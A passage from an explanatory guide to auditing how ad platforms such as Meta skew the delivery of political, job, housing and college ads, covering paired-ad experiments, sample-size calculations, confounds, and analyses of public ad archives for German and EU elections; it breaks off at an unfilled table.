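To test an ad's wording or image, an auditor needs to keep the linked page constant. The Sanders and Trump ads in the voter test differed in wording, image and linked page, so the 30-point gap between them reflects the combined effect of all three.

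The researchers had other reasons to doubt that reactions were the main cause. The short tests showed a skew even though hardly anyone had liked or shared the ads. In the week-long test, users shared the neutral ads less than the non-aligned ones, yet the neutral ads cost less. However, ads with a higher proportion of "like" and "love" reactions tended to cost less. That correlation was strong, at −0.91, but it was apparently calculated from six ads.

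### Differences between the two versions

Anyone who quotes the study should state which version the number comes from.

| | 2019 preprint | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ads in the voter test | 12, including neutral ads | 8, with no neutral ads |
| Price ratios in the linked-page test | 1.5 among conservatives, 1.2 among liberals | 1.4 among both |
| Stated shortfall in reach for non-aligned ads over a week | Over 25% | Over 20% |
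| Cost ratio at equal reach over a week | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3.5 |

The published version keeps the main findings but leaves out the neutral ad. This is unfortunate, because the ad's 47% figure is the only sign of which campaign's audience was more unusual.

The linked-page ratios may have changed because the researchers calculated them differently. The published version compares the cost of reaching the first 1,000 users in each audience, while the preprint compares the cost of reaching as many users as the non-aligned ad reached.

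In the only pair of totals that both versions give, the Trump ad reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad reached 17,964. The Sanders ad therefore reached 17.6% fewer, which matches neither stated shortfall. The published text may have divided by the smaller number, which gives 21%.

### Later tests with real parties

No one appears to have published a repeat of the partisan test on Meta's rebuilt system, or a comparable test on another platform. The closest successors are two European studies that reverse the design by keeping the ad's content the same and changing the party that places it.

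The first is the Dutch experiment behind *The Cost of Reach*. *Algorithmic Microtargeting?* (Votta, Dobber and colleagues, 2023) identifies the three parties as the green GroenLinks, the center-right VVD and the social-democratic PvdA. The ads ran in the first week of February 2022, at €2 a day each. The PvdA paid about a tenth less, which gave it over 1,000 more viewers per ad.

Before running the ads, the researchers predicted that relevant audiences would be cheaper to reach. Ads did cost less among higher-educated people, as expected, but an interest in politics made no significant difference to the cost, and people interested in the environment were more expensive to reach. The party with the most supporters also did not pay the least.

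For the 2024 European Parliament election, Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues recruited 30 parties in eight countries. Their paper, *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?*, covers 630 ads that encouraged people to vote, each with a budget of €1 a day for a week. Prices between parties in the same country differed by 4% on average and by up to 27%. Prices differed far more between countries, by up to 332% between Denmark and Hungary, so auditors should adjust for country before pooling prices across borders.

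A conference abstract for the same project, Votta's *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms*, says that a party's own voter base tends to be cheaper to reach. The fuller presentation calls this association weak and not always statistically significant.

These studies are consistent with Ali and colleagues' findings. A neutral call to vote gives the platform few political cues beyond the party's name, so we would expect smaller differences. Votta (2024) acknowledges in *Unveiling the Black Box* that the Dutch test covered only three parties and did not vary the content. The test therefore can't show how the platform would have delivered a partisan message.

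Such tests have become harder to repeat in Europe because Meta has banned political ads in the EU. Researchers still found more than 500 ads from parties and local candidates among about 7,000 Dutch-language ads, Dutch News reported in March 2026 in *Meta’s own ban on political advertising “is not working”*. But an auditor can hardly base a study on ads that break the platform's rules.

The data and tools for these tests were still available in the United States in 2024. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) used the same link between region and group to measure delivery by race on Meta. It also ran its trial ads with different voters from those in the main experiment, a precaution worth copying because early reactions could affect later delivery. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) combined audiences built from voter records with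 Meta's size estimates to study the political and racial make-up of about 19,000 targeting interests. Auditors can use its method to rebuild the audiences whenever a state releases new records.

### How many viewers a test needs

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, Ali and colleagues use a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

> Z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

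Here p₁ and p₂ are the Democratic shares of the two ads' audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers, and p is the Democratic share of both audiences combined. A Z above 2.576 or below −2.576 is significant at the 99% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a Z that far from zero in about 1 in 100 tests.

Suppose the Sanders and Trump ads each had 2,000 viewers. With shares of 69% and 39%, p is 54% and the denominator is about 0.0158. Z is therefore 0.30 ÷ 0.0158, or about 19, so random variation in who saw the ads can't plausibly explain the gap.

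The published version mostly relies on a quicker check, which treats a difference as significant if the 99% confidence intervals around the two shares don't overlap. Differences that pass this check are significant, but it misses some that the Z-test would detect. With 2,000 viewers per ad and shares near 50%, the intervals overlap whenever the gap is under about 5.8 points, while the Z-test finds gaps above 4.1 points significant. If the intervals overlap, an auditor should run the Z-test before reporting no skew.

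Before buying ads, the auditor can work out how many viewers each one needs:

> Viewers per ad = (2.576 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ gap²

The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real gap of the stated size four times out of five. For a 5-point gap around an even split, the calculation is 11.68 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 2,300 viewers per ad.

| Gap to detect | Viewers per ad |
|---|---|
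| 10 points | About 580 |
| 5 points | About 2,300 |
| 2.5 points | About 9,300 |
| 1 point | About 58,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of viewers the test needs. If travel shrinks a 5-point gap to 4 points, the test needs about 3,700 viewers per ad, which costs only about $55 per ad at $15 per 1,000 people.

The calculation is optimistic because it treats every viewer as an independent draw. On a real platform, one early prediction can affect thousands of impressions, and two copies of the same ad may reach different audiences. Running more copies of the ad, rather than reaching more viewers with each copy, fixes this.

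In the Dutch data, Votta and colleagues list five copies of each party's ad aimed at higher-educated users. The PvdA's copies reached between 12,632 and 13,138 people, GroenLinks's between 11,486 and 11,938, and the VVD's between 11,260 and 11,845. Reach varied little within each party, with a standard deviation of 1.5% to 2% of the average. Every PvdA copy reached more people than any copy from the other two parties, which is more convincing than a Z-score from a single pair.

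The partisan makeup of an ad's audience could vary more between identical copies than its reach does. If the Democratic share had a standard deviation of 3 points across identical copies, the difference between any single pair of ads would have a standard error of at least 4.2 points, however many people saw them. One pair would be enough to detect a 30-point gap but not a 5-point gap. With ten copies of each ad, the standard error from this source would fall to about 1.3 points, making a 5-point gap detectable.

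### What can go wrong

| Problem | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The platform matches one party's records to accounts more often | The size estimates differ, or the neutral ad is off balance | Trim the lists, and compare ads with each other and not with 50% |
| The paired ads bid against each other | The gap changes when each ad runs alone | Rerun some of the ads separately |
| The ads run at different times | Reports taken every few minutes show one ad starting late or stopping early | Discard the pair and run it again |
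| The budget is too small | The confidence intervals are wide and copies disagree | Calculate the sample size first, then repeat at several budgets |
| There is only one ad per side | Another ad for the same candidate gives a different gap | Use several ads per side and report each result |
| Viewers leave their home region | Reports list views in markets that the audience did not include | Drop those views and allow for some shrinkage in the rest |

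It is hard to keep paired ads from competing with each other. If both enter the same auction for a conservative user and the Trump ad wins, the Sanders ad loses that viewer, which could exaggerate the gap between their audiences. Ali and colleagues reran some campaigns separately and found skews of similar size. But separate runs can't replace simultaneous ones, because prices change over time. In the Dutch test, costs jumped on February 4 for all three parties. Because their ads ran at the same time, the differences between parties held steady, but a party's ads would have looked unusually cheap if they had run a week later.

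Ad review can also disrupt the timing. Facebook approved most of the researchers' ads within 30 minutes, but it took hours to review some and never approved a few. The researchers kept only the experiments in which Facebook approved every ad before the scheduled start.

The evidence that small-budget campaigns are hurt most is less clear than the preprint's abstract suggests. When the researchers varied the total budget from $10 to $100 per campaign, they saw similar skews at every level. That range covers most real advertisers, since an earlier analysis they cite found that 82% of political ads on Facebook cost less than $100, but it is too narrow to show much about a million-dollar campaign.

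The choice of ads is probably the biggest weakness. Trump and Sanders are unusually recognizable, and the study covers no other candidate from either party. A second advertising account gave similar results, so a quirk of one account is an unlikely explanation, but neither account had the history of a real campaign. The 2024 European study found that parties that had spent more in the past tended to pay higher prices, so a new account may not get the same prices as an established one.

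Paired tests also follow ads rather than people, which is why *The DSA's Blind Spot* rejects them as a way to check whether TikTok protects minors. Similarly, the North Carolina test can't show how many Democratic ads a typical Republican saw during the campaign.

### Running political ads for research

A test of this kind shows political ads to voters who haven't agreed to take part. An ethics board at Ali and colleagues' institution reviewed their plan and classed it as exempt from full oversight. They registered as political advertisers, linked to real pages on the topic of each ad and collected no data on individual users. They chose the two candidates who were already spending the most on Facebook, so that about $13,700 of extra advertising would make little difference. The ads ran months before the first votes of the primary season.

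A poster by the team, *Ad Delivery Algorithms The Hidden Arbiters of Political Messaging*, adds that the team did not use its National Science Foundation grant to pay for the ads. Any auditor with public funding should consider paying for ads with other money too, and should check whether election law treats the ads as campaign spending.

The researchers took no personal data from Facebook, but they uploaded about 531,000 voter records to it across the four audiences. The records were public, but the voters had not chosen to have them matched to their accounts. The European studies avoided uploading voter records by using the platform's ordinary targeting. They also had parties place nonpartisan ads from their own accounts, which is easier to defend but prevents researchers from testing partisan content.

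The other problem is that equal budgets don't buy equal exposure when delivery is skewed. Ali and colleagues gave both candidates the same budget, but in the week-long test the Trump ad reached 3,828 more conservatives than the Sanders ad. An auditor who wants to give both sides equal exposure could buy the missing exposure after the test and exclude those ads from the analysis.

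## Finding what causes the skew

A paired-ad test can show that a platform delivered two ads differently, but not why. Corpus and Koenecke name three main causes of delivery skew: predicted relevance, competition for users who cost more to reach, and real differences in how often groups engage with an ad. An auditor should also check the budget, the campaign's settings and any targeting that the advertiser hasn't disclosed.

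Several of these causes can operate at once, so the auditor has to vary one while holding the others fixed. Researchers have mostly done this with ads for jobs, housing and colleges, but the same methods work for political ads.

### The advertiser's hidden targeting

An audit can start by ruling out targeting, because a lopsided audience that the advertiser chose isn't delivery skew. Suppose 80% of the people who saw a candidate's ad were women. The campaign may have uploaded a list of donors who were mostly women, or asked for a "lookalike" audience of users similar to those on such a list. From outside, the result would look the same as if the campaign had targeted everyone and the platform's algorithm had delivered the ad mostly to women.

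An auditor can copy the ad and run it from a separate account to an audience whose makeup is known. If the copy reaches a balanced audience, the campaign's targeting is the most likely explanation for the skew, though the campaign's account history could also contribute.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) avoided hidden choices in targeting by building audiences from random phone numbers. The researchers uploaded 20 lists of a million numbers each, and Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. Because the lists didn't overlap, copies of an ad sent to different lists couldn't compete with each other.

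### Competition for costly users

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied a Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran it with a small careers website in 191 countries, targeting all adults. The maximum bid was $0.20 per click, but it was raised to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries where the ad had reached too few people.

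Men received about 2.53 million impressions and women 1.98 million, so men saw the ad 28% more often. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, at 45%.

Lambrecht and Tucker checked several explanations for the gap in reach. Women clicked on 0.18% of their impressions and men on 0.14%, so a lack of interest among the women who saw the ad can't explain it. Neither can low usage, because women were more active on Facebook. The gap didn't vary significantly with World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality, which makes it unlikely that the algorithm had learned each country's prejudices.

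Differences in ad prices fit the data better. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. This may be because women are more likely to shop after clicking on an ad. In data from a separate retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts. If shops outbid a careers website to show ads to women, the website's ad will go mostly to men.

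The click rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only people who saw the ad. If women cost more to reach, an ad with a fixed bid mainly reaches women the platform considers especially likely to click. That would raise women's click rate even if men and women in general were equally interested. An online survey of 152 people, which avoids this problem, found no significant difference in how likely men and women said they were to click.

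Lambrecht and Tucker also ran similar ads in the United States on three other platforms. The table gives women's share of impressions among users whose gender the platform reported. The costs per 1,000 impressions are calculated from the published spending, or from click rates and prices per click.

| Platform | Women's share of impressions | Click rate, women / men | Cost per 1,000 impressions, women / men |
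|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44% | 0.18% / 0.14% | About $0.21 / $0.17 |
| Google Display Network | 41% | 1.71% / 0.97% | About $3.42 / $1.84 |
| Instagram | 14% | 0.27% / 0.59% | About $4.70 / $5.61 |
| Twitter | 44% | Not reported | $0.59 / $0.71 |

Men saw the ad more often on all four platforms, but price doesn't clearly explain the gap on every one. On Facebook and Google, impressions among women cost more, as the competition explanation predicts. On Instagram, a click from a woman cost more, but an impression cost less. Lower predicted click rates could explain much of the gap there, although the figures for women come from only about four clicks. Impressions among women also cost less on Twitter. On both Instagram and Twitter, the ad may have lost the most expensive auctions for women, which wouldn't show up in the prices paid.

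### The effect of budget

If women cost more to reach, a larger budget should raise their share of the audience. Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, and changing nothing else. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. The correlation between budget and the male share was −0.88 when they targeted all US users and −0.73 when they used the phone-number lists.

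The ad's content stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain this shift. The result fits Lambrecht and Tucker's account and means that an advertiser can change the gender balance of an audience by about 10 points just by spending more.

Two ads with equal budgets may spend different amounts if one wins few auctions. Part of the gap between their audiences could then come from the difference in spending. An auditor should check what each ad spent and, if the amounts differ, compare the audiences at the point when both had spent the same amount.

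Competition affects both ads in a pair alike, so it can't by itself explain why each party's ad would reach more of its own side.

### Predicted relevance

To see how content affects delivery, Ali and colleagues ran a bodybuilding ad alongside a cosmetics ad, with the same budget and no gender targeting. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male on average, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% female.

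They then stripped both ads down to a link and a blank image, and put the parts back in stages. With only the link, the audiences were 48% and 40% male. Adding the text and headline changed little. Adding the image produced nearly the whole gap, and the audiences in that test were 91% and 5% male.

In another run, the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender balance of the audiences had roughly reversed, but men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly. This suggests that the platform had reclassified the ads, since users' behavior does not obviously explain the reversal.

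A stricter test used images that the platform could read but people couldn't see. The researchers took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made 98% transparent copies that looked like white squares on a phone or computer. They ran the ten originals, the ten copies and five truly blank images as 25 ads with the same headline, text and link.

Facebook delivered the transparent ads much as it delivered the visible ones. When the ads targeted the phone-number lists, those with "masculine" pictures reached audiences that were about 43% male, compared with 39% for those with "feminine" pictures. When the ads targeted all US users, the figures were about 58% and 44%. The larger pool probably gave the system more freedom to find users it predicted would be receptive.

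Viewers couldn't react differently to white squares, so the difference must have come from Facebook's automated reading of the images. But as in the linked-page test with political ads, the predictions could still reflect real preferences learned from past clicks.

An auditor who repeats the image test should check what users see. Facebook turned the transparent pictures into white squares under the "reach" objective, but under "traffic" it adjusted the contrast and made them visible again.

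### Job and housing ads

Delivering ads by relevance is hard to object to when the ads are for music. Ali and colleagues found that an ad for the year's top country albums reached an audience that was 80% White, compared with 45% for an ad for the top albums in general and 13% for one for hip-hop albums.

They then advertised 11 kinds of jobs, with five images for each. All 55 ads targeted the same people at the same time with the same budget. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

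The gender results are more reliable than the racial ones. Facebook reported gender directly, but the researchers had to infer race from region. They also ran the job ads with only one matching of races to regions, so a regional difference in interest could look like a racial one.

The researchers removed this problem for housing ads by running each ad twice, with the regions reversed the second time. The audience was about 27% White for luxury rentals and 49% White for cheap houses to buy. When the US housing department sued Facebook in March 2019, the company said the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system discriminated.

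These tests show that an ad's content affects who sees it, but they don't show whether the platform's predictions were accurate. Perhaps more men than women would have clicked on the lumber ads, or had the experience to get the jobs.

### Equivalent jobs and colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed this problem in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing jobs that require the same qualifications but whose current workforces differ. For example, two companies may both need delivery drivers, but one employs mostly men and the other mostly women. If the platform sends one ad mainly to men and the other mainly to women, differences in qualifications can't justify the skew. The platform has probably reproduced a pattern from each company's past.

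The same researchers later adapted this design to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. Black students made up 25% of enrollment at US for-profit colleges in 2022, but 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones, all of which offered online, part-time degrees and had fairly open admissions. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were.

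The first ads used the same headline apart from the college's name, and showed a campus or logo instead of people. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $50 and the traffic objective. The researchers ran every pair twice, with the races and regions reversed the second time.

In all six comparisons, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher proportion of Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The difference that was not significant came from one run of the pair with the smallest gap in Black enrollment, as we would expect if the platform were reproducing enrollment patterns.

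The researchers then used ads that the colleges had run themselves. The for-profit colleges' ads mostly showed Black people, while the public colleges' ads mostly showed White people. With these ads, the gap for Strayer and Colorado State widened from 7 points in one neutral test to 11 points in a realistic one, and the gap was now statistically significant for all three pairs.

This design doesn't completely separate inherited patterns from real interest. The colleges differed in reputation, and the ads named them and linked to the colleges' sites. Black users may have been more likely to click on an ad for a college that their friends had attended. The researchers tried to limit such influences by avoiding elite colleges and by not selecting the audience based on how close people were to any campus. They also argue that under US "disparate impact" law, which judges practices by their results,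 the platform would have to justify the difference.

Advertisers' past behavior may contribute to the skew. For-profit colleges have a history of aiming their recruitment at racial minorities. If the platform learned from the resulting clicks, those old targeting choices could affect how it delivers a new ad that has no racial targeting.

### Two parties' ads on the same issue

A political version of this design would use two parties that agree on an issue, such as limiting the price of insulin. The auditor would run each pair of ads to the same registered voters, with the regions reversed in half the runs, in three versions:

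1. Both ads have the same text and picture and don't name a party, but each links to a different party's page about insulin.
2. The ads are the same except that each now names its party.
3. Each party's ad is one that it has really used on the issue.

In the first version, users can't see which party is behind the ad until they click, so a gap between the two audiences' Democratic shares would come mainly from what the platform associates with each party's page. If the gap is larger in the second version, the party's name is contributing to it. Any further increase in the third version comes from differences in wording and imagery.

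Ali and colleagues warned in their political study that two campaigns running ads on the same issue might reach different shares of an audience, and pay different prices, just because their ads link to different pages. They thought this could be especially damaging in local races, where candidates often agree on some issues.

The comparison with jobs is limited because employers have a fairly clear standard for who is suited to a job, but nobody has to be qualified to see a political ad. Many Democrats would also rather hear from Democrats, even about insulin. The test can show that the platform responds to party, but not whether it should.

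To find out whether the predictions match voters' real interest, the platform would need to show each ad to a random sample of Democrats and Republicans and compare their click rates. Outsiders can only approximate this by paying to reach nearly everyone on a small list. Even that may fail. In the week-long political test, the neutral ad reached more conservatives than any other ad, but still only about 60% of their estimated number.

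### Campaign settings

The best evidence on settings comes from Burtch and colleagues. Most of them work for Meta, and outsiders can't check their data. They call the difference between the audiences of two versions of an ad "divergent delivery". They measured it for 86 user characteristics: the 72 numbers in Meta's user embedding and 14 simpler features such as age, gender and language.

For each characteristic, they calculated a standardized mean difference:

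> Standardized difference = (average in audience A − average in audience B) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much users vary within the two audiences. If one audience is 55% male and the other 45%, the standardized difference is 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 0.2. Burtch and colleagues' threshold of 0.2 therefore equals about 10 percentage points for an evenly split group. The 7-point racial gap between the two colleges' audiences would fall below that threshold.

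They also checked whether chance could explain the differences. If the audiences in each comparison were random samples of the same population, about 5% of comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05, and the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Tests | Number of tests | Differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift tests, with a no-ad control group | 3,204 | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 22% |
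| Matched settings, traffic goal | 16,035 | 29% |
| Matched settings, conversion goal | 8,173 | 14% |
| Matched settings, awareness goal | 612 | 5% |
| Strictest settings | 3 | 0% |
| Strictest settings, older tests | 17 | 3% |
| Case study | 1 | 0% |

"Matched settings" here means that both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding. The strictest group also had an awareness goal, one still image per version and almost no repeat showings.

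The 22% figure partly reflects small samples. Burtch and colleagues analyzed a tenth of the impressions from the A/B tests and included tests with as few as 30 sampled impressions per version. With samples that small, chance alone would push about 44% of differences above 0.2. The lift tests were far larger, so they had almost none of this noise. But 25% of the A/B comparisons had p-values below 0.05, five times what chance would produce, so much of the imbalance is real.

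The campaign goal matters more than whether the other settings match. Among tests with a traffic goal, requiring the same audience, budget and bidding didn't reduce the share with large differences (26% before, 29% after). Among awareness tests, the same requirement cut the share from 12% to 5%. Awareness goals, which include reach, depend less on showing ads to people who are likely to click.

No imbalance appeared under the strictest settings, but only three tests used them. The researchers found 17 more by searching two years of older data. The p-values in those tests were consistent with chance, although about 3% of the differences exceeded 0.2. The case study, a four-day test of five ads, also showed no sign of imbalance. It used the reach objective and was limited to the Facebook news feed and one showing per person per week.

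Outside advertisers can check only age and gender in their test results. Burtch and colleagues advise them to look for t-statistics, which measure how unlikely a difference is to be due to chance, above 1.5. In the awareness tests, hidden imbalances started to appear beyond that point. This threshold is very strict. With seven independent checks, a perfectly balanced test would produce at least one result above 1.5 about six times in ten, so such a result is a reason to repeat the test, not proof of skew.

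### Does this conflict with the political results?

The North Carolina voter test used the traffic objective. Burtch and colleagues would also expect different audiences in that case, so their findings don't conflict with the test.

The linked-page and week-long political tests by Ali and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those findings. Both showed a political skew even though they used the reach objective, equal budgets and a limit of one showing per person per week, which is close to the strictest settings.

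The most likely explanation is that the ads differed more in the political tests than in the A/B tests. A/B tests compare versions of one advertiser's campaign, and Burtch and colleagues checked that the images differed but not by how much. Two photos of the same shoe, unlike ads for Trump and Sanders, give the platform little basis for choosing different audiences. In the linked-page test, the ads looked the same, but the platform read the pages they linked to, which came from opposing campaigns.

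Placement could also have contributed. The case study's ads ran only in the Facebook news feed, while the political study doesn't mention restricting where its ads appeared. If the system showed one ad more often on Instagram, that could have made the audiences differ. The political results are also from 2019, before Meta rebuilt much of its ad system.

The checks might also have missed a political skew. None of the 14 simpler features records politics, so any political difference could appear only in the embedding. The 30-point gap in the voter test equals a standardized difference of about 0.63. If the embedding captured party perfectly but spread it evenly over 72 independent numbers, each number would differ by only about 0.07, well below the 0.2 threshold.

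The p-values are more sensitive than the threshold. The three strictest tests had about 60,000 users per version, enough to detect even a 5-point party gap spread in this way. The case study's analysis used only about 3,600 impressions per version, so it would probably have missed a gap that small.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Strict settings can produce balanced audiences for some ads, but nobody has shown that they do so for ads from opposing candidates.

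### An experiment that would settle it

The deciding test would run partisan ads on Meta's current system under the strictest settings, and again under the traffic objective:

1. Build audiences of registered Democrats and Republicans from different regions, then build a second set with the regions reversed.
2. Randomly divide each audience into equal parts before uploading it, and give each part one ad. No one then sees two of the ads, and the ads don't compete with each other.
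3. Run several copies of a Democratic ad and a Republican ad, each with one still image, at the same time and with the same budget.
4. In half the runs, use the reach objective, allow one showing per person per week and place the ads only in the Facebook news feed. In the other half, change only the objective to traffic, and keep the frequency limit if Meta allows it.
5. Compare the Democratic share of the two ads' audiences with the variation among copies of the same ad.

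The budget should cover only a small part of each audience, perhaps a tenth, so that the platform has room to choose.

If the party gap appears under the traffic objective but disappears under the reach objective, the objective is the main cause, and campaigns can largely avoid the skew by choosing reach. If the gap persists under reach, Burtch and colleagues' settings don't work for partisan ads. Meta could run a more precise version of this test by adding recorded or inferred party to the characteristics it already checks.

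The table lists what each cause predicts and how to test for it.

| Cause | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden targeting | The skew disappears when someone else runs the ad to a known audience | Copy the ad, or get the campaign's settings |
| Competition for costly users | Ads reach fewer people in the expensive group, whatever their content | Run a neutral ad at the same time and compare prices by group |
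| Budget | The share of expensive users rises with spending | Run one ad at several budgets |
| Predicted relevance | Ads that look identical to users reach different audiences from the start | Change only what the platform can read, such as a transparent image or the linked page |
| Real differences in engagement | Groups click at different rates even when the platform doesn't choose who sees the ad | Show the ad to a random sample of each group |
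| Inherited patterns | Equivalent offers reach different groups, in line with each advertiser's past audience | Pair equivalent jobs, colleges or party ads on one issue |
| Campaign settings | The gap shrinks under the reach objective, with one placement and a frequency limit | Run the same pair under reach and under traffic |

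## Using public ad archives to measure audiences and prices

Paired-ad tests cover only the ads that researchers buy. To study how a platform delivered parties' own ads, an auditor can use an ad archive, a public database of political ads. Archives cover far more ads than experiments do. The German study by Bär and colleagues covers 81,549 ads, while the North Carolina voter test covers 12. But archived ads can differ in audience, budget and timing, so an auditor can find a gap between parties much more easily than explain it.

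### What Meta's archive contains

Meta's Ad Library covers political ads from the past seven years. For each ad, it lists the text, the page that ran it, the sponsor, dates, platforms, spending and impressions, and breaks down the audience by age, gender and region. The separate Meta Ad Targeting Dataset records the targeting settings of political ads published since August 2020. Researchers need Meta's approval to use it.

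Neither source includes the campaign's objective, its bids, the click rates or Meta's predictions of relevance. The targeting data can show that a campaign uploaded a list of people, but not who was on it.

Meta gives spending and impressions only as ranges, and researchers usually take the midpoint of each. This works well enough for large ads but not for very small ones. For an ad that cost under €100 and had fewer than 1,000 impressions, the midpoints are about €50 and 500 impressions, or 10 impressions per euro. If the ad really cost €5 and had 900 impressions, it got 180 impressions per euro.

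### From raw records to a gap between parties

An archive study has six steps:

1. **Collect the ads.** Meta's search tool for researchers requires a keyword or an advertiser's name, and its country filter lets in ads aimed at people elsewhere. Capozzi searched for election terms in German, French and Italian, then kept only ads with more than half their impressions in Switzerland. That cut 40,044 ads to 34,559.
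2. **Match them to parties.** In their European study, Bär and colleagues compared page and sponsor names with lists of candidates and parties. They looked for exact matches, then for names inside longer names, then for near-identical spellings, and checked ambiguous cases by hand. Capozzi labelled 1,224 pages by hand and found that 281 belonged to newspapers, charities and other groups outside the parties.
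3. **Recover the targeting.** This means looking up each ad's settings in the targeting dataset, as far as Meta provides them.
4. **Calculate the gaps.** The auditor compares each party's audience with the one it targeted or with other parties' audiences, and compares prices in CPM or impressions per euro.
5. **Add controls.** A regression estimates how much of the gap remains between ads that are alike in other recorded ways, such as timing.
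6. **Test robustness.** The auditor changes the dates, the measure and the controls, and checks whether the gap survives.

### Prices in Germany's 2021 election

Bär and colleagues collected ads that Germany's six main parties and their candidates started between July 1, 2021 and election day, September 26. The ads cost €9.8 million in total. Each purchase counts as a separate ad, even if the image and text are the same.

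The average in the study was 126.71 impressions per euro. The Greens averaged 36.18, while the far-right AfD averaged 203.49, more than five times as many. The table also shows each party's overall impressions per euro, calculated from the study's totals.

| Party | Ads | Spending per ad | Impressions per euro, average ad | Impressions per euro, party total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 38,604 | €93 | 36 | 57 |
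| SPD (center-left) | 12,525 | €122 | Not stated | 111 |
| Union (center-right) | 15,349 | €152 | Not stated | 128 |
| AfD (far-right) | 2,487 | €232 | 203 | 151 |
| Left | 2,257 | €173 | Not stated | 192 |
| FDP (liberal) | 10,327 | €133 | 182 | 233 |

By party totals, the AfD ranks third, behind the FDP and the Left, and its lead over the Greens shrinks from more than fivefold to less than threefold. The study's claim that Meta's algorithm favors populists therefore depends on weighting all ads equally, regardless of size. The finding that the Greens are at a disadvantage is more robust, because they did badly on both measures.

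Rounding may still explain part of that disadvantage. The average Green ad cost about €93, so if the ranges were €100 wide, more than half the party's ads must have been in the lowest range, where the midpoint is a poor estimate of the price.

The overall average of 127 is probably the average of the six party averages rather than an average over all ads. The Greens ran nearly half the ads, so an average over all ads could reach 127 only if the SPD, Union and Left together averaged about 218, higher than the AfD's average. Dividing all impressions by all spending gives 118, or 112 using the study's rounded totals.

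### What the party regression controls for

In the regression, the AfD's ads got more impressions per euro than any other party's, all else equal. The difference was 148.88 impressions per euro compared with the Greens, 99.86 with the SPD, 91.09 with the Union, 81.97 with the Left and 21.25 with the FDP.

The comparison controls for only five things: the ad's tone, the weekday it started, how long it ran, whether it ran on Facebook, Instagram or both, and whether it came from a candidate's page. These controls account for only about a tenth of the raw gap between the AfD and the Greens. Adding controls for the time left until the election or the number of competing political ads didn't change the party results.

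The list leaves out targeting, which Bär and colleagues analyzed separately. They ran one regression on targeting, one on demographics and one on ad characteristics including party, because overlapping variables in a single model are hard to interpret. The first two show that the audience also matters a great deal. Ads with about 18 more exclusion criteria, such as interests or employers to avoid, got 68 fewer impressions per euro. Ads aimed only at women got 44 more impressions per euro than ads aimed at everyone, and ads aimed only at men got 38 more.

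Ads that used targeting beyond age, gender and place were cheaper per impression than ads that didn't for the AfD, FDP and Left, but more expensive for the Greens, SPD and Union. A more telling comparison would include only the about 22,600 ads (28%) without such targeting and check whether the AfD still led.

The researchers put all their variables into one random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 40% of the variation in impressions per euro, and its typical error was almost as large as the average number of impressions per euro. However, the formula printed in the paper for the 40% figure gives a correlation, not its square, so if the researchers used it as printed, the model explained only 16%. They rightly conclude that the public data leave out much of what determines price. The unexplained variation includes the effects of objectives,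 bids and rounding errors as well as the algorithm.

They then compared each party's results with the model's predictions. The FDP got 12.83 more impressions per euro than predicted. The AfD got 2.81 more, which is 2% of the average. The paper's discussion calls the gap "particularly wide" for the AfD, though the FDP's gap is over four times as large.

These small remainders don't show that the algorithm treats parties equally either, because the model's inputs included the party that placed each ad. If the model learned that AfD ads are cheap, it would predict a low price for them, and the remainder would not show the AfD's advantage. An auditor should train such a model without the party variable and then compare its errors across parties.

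### Targeted and actual audiences in Germany

Bär and colleagues also compared the audience each party targeted with the one it reached, giving more weight to ads that cost more. Five parties reached younger people than they had targeted, perhaps because Meta's active users are younger than the settings imply. But the AfD reached older people than it had targeted, which a younger user base can't explain. The Greens had the largest shift in age, at 6.35 years, and the SPD the smallest, at 4.61.

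Every party except the Greens reached fewer women than it had targeted. In the AfD's case, the male share was about 13 points above target. For the Greens it was about 8 points below. (The paper gives percentages, but they appear to be percentage points.)

Both shifts match the parties' voters, since the Greens do well among young women and the AfD among older men. Meta's predictions could have produced this pattern, but the parties could also have produced it by using interests or uploaded lists to find their own supporters. The comparison doesn't rule this out because it covers only age and gender settings.

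### Gender gaps in the 2024 European elections

For the European study, the larger of the two, Bär and colleagues gathered 110,468 ads that ran in 25 of the 27 EU countries during the three months before the vote on June 6–9, 2024. They left out France and Portugal, which restrict political ads before elections. They used the PopuList, a database compiled by political scientists, to decide which parties were populist, far-right or far-left.

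Men accounted for 54.1% of all views. For ads that didn't target by gender, the researchers used regression to compare parties on men's share of viewers minus women's share.

| Ads from | Compared with | Difference in excess male share | Difference in men's share of viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
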